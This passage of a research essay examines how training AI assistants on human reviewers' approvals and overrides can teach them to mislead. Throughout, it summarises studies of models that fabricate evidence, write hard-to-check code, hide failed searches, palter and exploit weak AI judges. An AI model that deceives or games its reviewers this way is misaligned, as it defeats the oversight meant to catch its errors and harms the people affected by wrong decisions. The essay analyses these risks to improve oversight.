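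The reviewers kept trying. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). Between 71 and 90 percent of reviewers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

The trained models' outputs contain examples of all three effects. Reviewers often began by looking for code that fails in unusual cases, such as by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these obvious mistakes, and its wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote. On one problem, its program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program, but the original model's mistake was much easier to find.

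The trained model's wrong programs also took more work to check. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

Invented evidence made reviewers more confident. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and a reviewer wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model invented evidence too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Reviewers marked more of the wrong reading answers as certainly correct when they came from the trained model. For its programs, they more often chose 75 percent confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

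Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the training algorithm alone, caused most of the effect. They also tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognizing a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with flawed rewards.

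The models were trained on substitutes for human judgment, not on the human reviewers' decisions, yet what they learned also worked on people. A company that trained on an override log would be using its own reviewers' decisions directly, and would reward whatever got past them.

### Problems in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment but came to doubt it. When they reran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of the questions. Even before this training, the model had answered B 88.5 percent of the time. They found several faults that could explain this pattern.

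Both the task-specific and the general reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. That isn't enough to tell whether an answer is right, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to fewer than 500, so the model in training saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged the shortened one insufficient to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The model in training had to guess on those questions, so it could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly.

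The programming task had a milder version of this problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may encourage dense code, which is one reason the trained model's programs were hard to review. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

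They corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could handle longer texts. They also told the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. They had reproduced the published pattern with the original code: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. After the corrections, accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent.

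Chandna and colleagues then kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This comparison doesn't support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The full passages account for the large gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new instructions seem to have been enough to remove the pattern. Chandna and colleagues did not test those two changes separately.

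The failed replication also did not repeat the part with human reviewers. It is strong evidence that a model with enough information can learn to answer correctly, but 72 percent accuracy still leaves 28 percent of answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would find those errors easier or harder to catch than before.

Chandna and colleagues call it "clearly true" in theory that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Carroll also worked on the experiments described earlier, in which a chatbot learned to pick out gullible users. But Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF with paid annotators has this effect, or that the effect would be as large as the published figures. Override logs are closer to user feedback than to paid annotation, so the concession applies to them more directly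 than the criticism does.

### What survives of the result

The original team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate the flawed supervision of real reviewers, who don't have time to check long articles. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They defended the shortened inputs by pointing out that popular training software often shortens texts and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They still described the deception as unintended, but conceded that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

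Part of this reply is hard to reconcile with the paper, which described the setup as standard. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for an abbreviation. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier study behind this design had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

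The human measurements still stand, because the critique doesn't dispute them. These particular models did get more wrong answers past people who had the evidence in front of them but too little time to read it. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read perhaps a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. The claim that standard training produces this effect no longer holds, at least for the reading task, and we can infer little about other systems from the size of the effect. The programming result holds up better, though nobody has tested it with the full problem descriptions.

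The reward model never saw the passage, but this looks less like a bug when compared with a claims desk, where a clerk who approves letters without opening the file gives the same kind of feedback. The setup imitates the least careful clerks fairly well, but not the rest. Shortening the input to the model being trained is harder to defend, because an insurer would normally give its assistant the whole file, and an assistant that can work out the right decision doesn't have to bluff.

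A newer experiment avoids both faults. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether a critic can help a judge, but it includes a comparison run without a critic that measured both approval and correctness. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

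The judge's approval kept rising during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73 percent and then declined, and the judge's votes became a worse guide to which answers were right. A run that used the answer key as its reward reached 77 percent. The model learned to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes sooner. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. An insurer in that position would see only that the judge's approval of its assistant was rising.

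Here the model had everything it needed to solve the problems, and the judge saw the complete question and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. But the judge was a fixed AI model. Unlike a fixed model, people might eventually notice a new kind of trick, but they also get tired. This is therefore good evidence about how models learn to exploit a weak judge in training, but only indirect evidence about clerks.

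### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

The reviewers discussed so far missed errors they could in principle have found. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when reviewers see only part of what the system did, training can go wrong even if they judge sensibly.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$. The reviewer doesn't see $s$ but only an observation $o$, such as a finished letter or a summary of the steps taken. From $o$ the reviewer forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about what might have happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

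$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF treats these judgments as if the reviewer had seen everything, so it trains the model to maximize the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which means doing what looks best to the reviewer.

Suppose the assistant has to search old records before the insurer pays a claim, in case the insurer has already paid for the same floor. The search fails half the time. A successful search is worth 10. A failed search is worth 2 if the assistant reports it, because the clerk then has to search by hand. It is worth −4 if the assistant doesn't report it, because the insurer may pay twice. The clerk sees only whether the draft includes a warning.

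A trusting clerk assumes that the search worked in 90 percent of drafts without a warning, so such a draft looks worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 4 = 8.6$. A wary clerk assumes that it worked in only 20 percent of them, so the same draft looks worth −1.2. The assistant could also prove that a search worked by attaching the full search log. Reading the log takes the clerk's time, which lowers the value of a successful search from 10 to 7. With these invented numbers, the averages are:

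| What the assistant does | True value | As a trusting clerk sees it | As a wary clerk sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failed searches | 6 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Hides failed searches | 3 | 8.6 | −1.2 |
| Reports failures and attaches logs of successes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Feedback from the trusting clerk teaches the assistant to hide failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. They say a policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it looks better and makes the reviewer overestimate its work by more on average. Hiding failures raises the average overestimate from 0 to 6.3. The chatbot that passed off failed bookings as successes did the same thing.

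Feedback from the wary clerk teaches the assistant to attach the logs, an example of overjustification. One policy shows overjustification relative to another if the reviewer underestimates its work by less but its true value is lower. Attaching the logs cuts the average underestimate from 5.6 to 0 but lowers the true value by 1.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

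Simply reporting failed searches is the best policy, but in this example it never looks best, however trusting the clerk is. If the clerk believes that more than about 61 percent of drafts without a warning had a successful search, hiding failures looks best. Below that, attaching the logs looks best. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this: a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.

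It also assumes that reviewers don't know which policy the model follows. A clerk who knew that the assistant hid failures and how often searches fail would correctly value its drafts at 3 on average. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic for reviewers to know the policy, and this seems especially so for an assistant that changes with every update.

The proof covers feedback that compares outputs, and it extends to DPO, so it applies fairly well to preference pairs from an override log. It doesn't cover training that only penalizes overrides. But if clerks override drafts that look bad to them, the penalty should push the model in the same direction.

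Lang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, in which the training method corrects for reviewers' partial view using information about what they believe when they see a given output. They tried this in four small simulated cases where an agent installs software and ordinary RLHF goes wrong, and it led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback couldn't be used to learn how much harm suppressing them did. An insurer using this remedy would also need to know how trusting each clerk is.

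### Vague and selective wording

A model can make an error hard to find without stating anything false. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth. They studied two small Llama models from earlier research, trained to maximize users' immediate satisfaction in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of features, which might show that the cheapest product had the feature, show that it didn't, or leave the question open.

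After training, customers gave more than 80 percent of responses the top rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48 percent increase. Training also made one of the models, Llama-3-8B, much more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature. These claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent of responses when the table did not show whether the product had the feature, and from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the table showed that it did not.

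The model apparently still had the right information. Liang and colleagues estimated its belief $p$ that a statement was true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and compared this with $y$, which is 1 if it told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it told them that it was false. Their index of indifference to truth is

$$1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

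They also counted four kinds of misleading language. "Weasel words" are vague qualifiers, as in "studies suggest our product may help". "Paltering" means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. "Unverified claims" come without evidence, and "empty rhetoric" adds only style. All four became more common in the shop, with paltering and unverified claims increasing the most.

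Paltering was also the most harmful after training. Before training, it was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the scale Liang and colleagues used to score how well customers' purchases served them. Afterward, the loss was 0.89. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after, and weasel words no longer did measurable harm. The regression can't prove that the wording caused the bad purchases, but the pattern suggests that checking drafts sentence by sentence is risky. Every sentence in a denial can be true even if the insurance assistant writes that the photographs show old water stains and omits the plumber's invoice.

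These counts depend on an AI judge. People disagreed a lot about what to label as misleading, though the judge matched the majority view 70 to 90 percent of the time. The figures on false claims are more reliable, because the researchers knew what the table contained. The increases were much smaller outside the shop. In a test of 2,400 other situations, each kind of language became about 8 to 10 percent more common.

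The shop resembles an override log in that customers give their ratings before using the product. However, the customers were less able to check what they were told than clerks were, since they couldn't look up the features themselves.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested confidence more directly. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to tell a model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

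Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more when the text sounded assertive and fewer when it sounded cautious. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they reported. By the researchers' count, cautious texts had fewer factual errors than texts written without special instructions, but crowdworkers reported more in them. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious texts had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

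If clerks react in the same way, a confident tone lowers $d$ and a cautious one raises the false override rate $f$. A penalty on overrides would then discourage the assistant from admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified. Clerks would lose statements like "I could not confirm the date of the leak," from which they learn what to check.

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each text's assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that confidence raises scores, since better texts may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which had gone through extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. Crowdworkers judging product descriptions in 2023 are also very different from claims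 clerks, who know the contract and may have learned to distrust a confident letter.

### How persuasive current models can be

Newer models are much better at persuading people than the ones in these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The strongest human group in its first study was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more.

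This experiment is evidence only of ability. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people and did not train them on anyone's approval or objections, so the experiment does not show that training on overrides would lead a model to use this ability on its reviewers.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues does give some idea of what such a model could do. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups compared, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2$ of 0.89 and 0.75). People were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with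 people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

A draft with 37 claims would take a clerk much longer to check than one with 12, and these results suggest it might also be more convincing. Limiting length might therefore help, but Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Clerks also have an advantage over the people in these conversations, because they have the claim file and a duty to look at it.

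When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about politics but matters less at a claims desk, where the clerk only has to be convinced for the few minutes it takes to approve a letter.

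## How review weakens as the loop repeats

Reviewers may also check less over time. If clerks seldom find anything wrong, they come to trust the assistant, check fewer of its drafts and miss more errors. The log records the flawed drafts as accepted, so training treats them as examples to follow. Clerks then object less often to the next version, which seems to justify their trust.

Suppose that over three rounds of training, the assistant's error rate stays at 10 percent and the clerks' false override rate stays at 5 percent, while the clerks' detection rate falls from 60 to 30 to 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the rest of the table follows from the formula for the override rate.

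| Round | Detection rate | Override rate | Accepted drafts that are wrong | Overrides that correct a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 2 | 30% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 18% |

The override rate has almost halved, although the assistant's drafts are just as bad as before. By round 3, errors are nearly as common among accepted drafts as among all drafts, so an assistant that imitates accepted drafts is more or less copying itself. Most of the remaining overrides change correct drafts, so they are poor training data too. The reward for being right, $d - f$, has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 5.

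The example leaves out that training on hidden errors would probably raise the error rate, and that clerks who check less would probably also override fewer correct drafts. If the false override rate fell to 1 percent in round 3, about half of the overrides would correct real errors, but the overall override rate would drop to 1.9 percent and about 9 percent of accepted drafts would still be wrong.

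Researchers have studied the two halves of this loop separately, retraining mostly in simulated hospitals and human review mostly in settings where no model was learning from the reviewers.

### Learning from outcomes the model influenced

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctor believes it and gives the patient painkillers instead of treatment. The patient dies, so the hospital's records match the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from them.

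The simulation used data from 31,269 real hospital stays, about 10 percent of which ended in death. The model processed the patients in batches. Whenever it predicted death for someone who had survived, the simulation changed that patient's record to a death with probability $\gamma$, which represented the doctors' trust in the model. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They set aside some unaltered records to measure its real performance.

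At first, the model raised false alarms for 20 percent of the patients who survived. When doctors trusted it completely, this share kept growing over dozens of updates. After each update, the researchers reset the cutoff for predicting death so that the false alarm rate would be 20 percent on all the data collected so far. This didn't keep the actual rate at 20 percent, because that data now listed many of the model's false alarms as real deaths.

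AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived. AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even though the line between predicted deaths and predicted survivals moved.

A model updated with each new year of data did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated when the records were clean, but it did worse when the model's predictions affected the records.

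In one version of the simulation, doctors trusted the model less as its false alarm rate rose. This slowed the damage with one type of model but not with another. The second model's false alarms became rarer on the older records that the researchers used to set the level of trust, so the simulated doctors trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients.

Adam and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case, and their doctors followed a simple rule rather than making judgments. But in one respect, an override log makes it easier for a model's errors to return as training data. A wrong denial is logged as correct whenever the clerk doesn't override it, while a false prediction of death is recorded as correct only if it changes what happens to the patient.

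The same team examined partial correction by people in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). One model began with a false alarm rate of 20 percent, but a random half of its false alarms never reached the training data. Another began at 10 percent, with no corrections. Both initially added about the same number of wrong labels, yet the first model held up much better. The second model had a stricter cutoff, which removed only borderline errors, while the random corrections also removed errors the first model was confident about.

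This is encouraging for human review, because clerks who caught half of every kind of error would slow the loop a good deal. But errors that clerks always miss, such as those about the exclusion at the back of the contract, would keep returning as approved examples.

Even correct predictions can corrupt the data used for retraining. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records from 130,000 patients to simulate models whose warnings save lives. When a warning leads to extra care and the patient survives, the records show a dangerous condition followed by a good outcome. In their intensive-care example, warnings prevented death for only 5 percent of correctly flagged patients, yet after one retraining the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged fell from 44 to 27 percent. Liley, Emerson and colleagues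 (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, had already explained in theory why updating a model in use can have this effect.

The loss looks smaller in a simulation based on how clinicians at one hospital responded to alerts. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 percent, but the losses added up over time. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, which is far from the blind trust in the worst case.

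### Approving out of habit

The simulations took the doctors' trust as given, so they don't show whether real reviewers check less as they gain experience. The best evidence on that comes from GitHub, where AI agents propose changes to shared code. People review these proposals, called pull requests, and can approve them, ask for changes or just comment.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Between the first and last tenth, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent of reviews, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Meanwhile, approval of code written by people declined in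 the same repositories.

These records closely resemble an override log, though nothing suggests that the agents trained on them. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the change better than justified trust, because people who approved more also commented less. That argument is weaker than it looks, because good code needs fewer comments and a reviewer who approves a change probably has less to write about it anyway. The agents may also have improved, since all four main agents received updates during the study and the researchers had no measure of code quality. However, a person's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation.

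The median time from submission to review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because queues got longer rather than because reviewers spent longer reading. A company can't use a reviewer's response time as proof of careful review.

Many agents that work on a user's computer ask for permission before they run a command or open a file, which creates another kind of review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Careful review of the finished code is therefore weak evidence that anyone watched how the agent produced it. The developers reported their own behavior, so the figures might understate carelessness.

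Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. So reviewers can stop checking even if they don't believe the system has improved.

Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. We can't estimate from these reports how common the problem is among all users.

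Usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gives mixed evidence on whether review weakens as users gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. But more experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

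Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that require more correction. The change matters to a developer using an override log because an experienced user who doesn't interrupt may not have been watching, whereas a beginner who approves an action has at least seen the request.

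### Following wrong advice

Reviewers can also read a draft, form the right opinion and then drop it because the machine's output differs. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes measuring it by counting how often people give up a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. This separates automation bias from mistakes the person would have made alone.

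*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, received advice and could then change their answer. Automation bias occurred in 3.9 to 9.0 percent of cases, depending on the group. Those rates are modest, but participants had to answer before seeing the advice. A clerk usually sees the assistant's draft first and may never form an independent opinion.

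*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Less experienced staff agreed with wrong advice more often, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to verify. Explanations didn't reliably help and sometimes increased trust in a wrong recommendation.

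The evidence that time pressure weakens review is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task, and that automation bias also occurs when people have only one thing to do. An insurer that gave its clerks more time per claim might therefore see less improvement than it expected.

A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the chatbot prepared assessments before patients saw a specialist. If doctors had adopted its wording or conclusions wholesale, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than guessing, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against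 wholesale copying, but these comparisons would be less likely to reveal an occasional wrong assessment that a doctor accepted, which is the kind of case that matters most in an override log.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who still checks every draft may become worse at finding errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The researchers studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. They counted only those done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

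Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. This drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of it.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

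| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors maintained their detection rates without AI.

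The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on AI may therefore make people less attentive while they use it, without destroying their skill. That would reassure an insurer that withdrew its assistant more than one that kept it, because clerks review drafts while they are using the system. The Norwegian trial was also small, and it counted larger polyps instead of adenomas.

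Neither study involved reviewing an AI's finished decision. Looking for growths on a screen is a visual skill, and a clerk's knowledge of a contract may fade more slowly. It may also fade faster if the assistant writes every first draft and clerks no longer have to work out claims themselves.

### How tennis umpires changed their errors

People may also change which mistakes they make when someone can overrule them. Professional tennis provides an unusually clean test of this. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If the umpires were wrong, the stadium screen showed the error and the call was reversed.

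*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's singles tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review to 589 with it. Hawk-Eye recorded every bounce in both groups, so the researchers could measure errors even when nobody challenged the call.

With review in place, umpires called more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25 percent. For balls that landed equally close inside the line, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument.

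During a match, umpires also shifted their next close calls away from a mistake that had just been publicly reversed, and they shifted more after a wrong "out" call. Knowing that a machine would catch their errors didn't make them careless. Their overall error rate within 100 millimeters of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, although that difference could be due to chance.

Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error was still sizable but no longer statistically significant. The adjustments within matches strengthen the case that umpires were responding to reversals.

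Like the AI model in override training, umpires make the first decision and somebody else can reverse it. They started favoring the error that caused less trouble, even without a numerical reward. Clerks could do the same if a supervisor reviewed their work. If the insurer asked them to justify every override but never an acceptance, they would have a reason to accept doubtful drafts, because only a wrong override could lead to an awkward conversation.

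Such a shift may not show up in the total number of errors. Almog and colleagues calculate that accounting for the umpires' response makes Hawk-Eye review look more valuable if both kinds of error are equally harmful, but less valuable if an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected "out" mistake. An insurer would similarly need to know whether its clerks' remaining errors were small overpayments or wrongful denials.

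### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers and developers

The European Union's AI Act addresses both halves of the loop for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people overseeing a system should be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Many ordinary office assistants aren't high-risk, so neither article covers them. It is also debatable how far Article 15 applies when a company retrains a model separately and releases it as a new version.

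Awareness of the risks may not be enough to make reviewers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless, since heavy users may hear about more incidents. But it gives little reason to expect a warning about automation bias to change how clerks work.

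*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as first a problem of organization and then one of screen design. Reviewers need to know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases in which it is wrong. They also need information about the system's limits when they decide, and overriding shouldn't hurt their careers when their employer measures output. That last condition matters for the claims desk, where each override takes time and makes it harder for a clerk to meet a daily quota.

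### When review stays stable or improves

Reviewers don't always defer more over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who followed a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back toward their earlier habits. Clerks might not do the same, since judges may have strong views and a good deal of freedom to act on them. Several conditions seem to help keep trust from turning into carelessness.

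One is that reviewers learn about the errors they missed. Return to the three invented rounds, in which the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and suppose clerks judge it by the errors they hear about:

| Hidden errors that clerks later learn about | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Half | 8% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If clerks never learn of the hidden errors, they see the assistant's apparent error rate fall from 6 percent of drafts to 1 percent, and it is reasonable for them to relax. If appeals expose half of the hidden errors, the apparent rate falls much less. But clerks need to see the outcomes of both kinds of mistake. A household will appeal a wrongful denial but probably won't complain about being paid too much. Clerks who learned of errors only through appeals might start approving doubtful payments, much as the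 umpires started calling more balls "in".

Feedback also has to reach the reviewer soon enough to be useful. Tennis umpires got feedback within moments and adjusted in the same match. For programmers, Yu and colleagues suggest slower feedback in the form of a chart showing each reviewer's approval rate next to the defects later found in the code. They also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. They did not test any of these ideas.

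Checking is easier for somebody who already knows the answer. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes how reporters at the newspaper Bergens Tidende check AI summaries of their own articles. An editor there estimated that a check takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write a summary by hand, and guessed that about one summary in ten needs a fix. These are estimates from one newsroom, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund the research center he directs. Still, the idea that knowing the material makes checking easier is persuasive, and it suggests sending a draft back to the clerk who spoke to the household instead of to whoever is free.

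Reviewers may also do better with fewer decisions to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the damage from mistakes, cut its permission requests by 84 percent. If the sandbox is set up correctly, this leaves reviewers more attention for the remaining requests, though it doesn't prove that they examine those requests more carefully.

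Finally, software can make people think before it shows them an answer. In two online experiments described by Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya had 316 and 964 participants choose exercise prescriptions for fictional patients. A system trained by reinforcement learning decided each time whether to show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. When the system was rewarded for the accuracy of people's final decisions, people chose significantly better than when software always gave them a recommendation with an explanation.

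The task was short and the participants weren't professionals, so it's unclear whether the benefit would last through months of routine claims. The experiments did use the same kind of training that can teach a model to avoid objections, but the researchers knew the right prescriptions, so they could reward correct decisions whether or not the person had agreed with the AI.

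## Collecting corrections that stay informative

Most employers have no answer key, so they have to make better use of the overrides they collect, and it helps to know why people made them. A clerk might change a denial to a payment because the draft misreads the contract, because the household mentioned something on the phone, or because a manager wants every burst-pipe claim paid this week. Only a misread contract means the assistant reasoned badly, but all three overrides look the same in the log.

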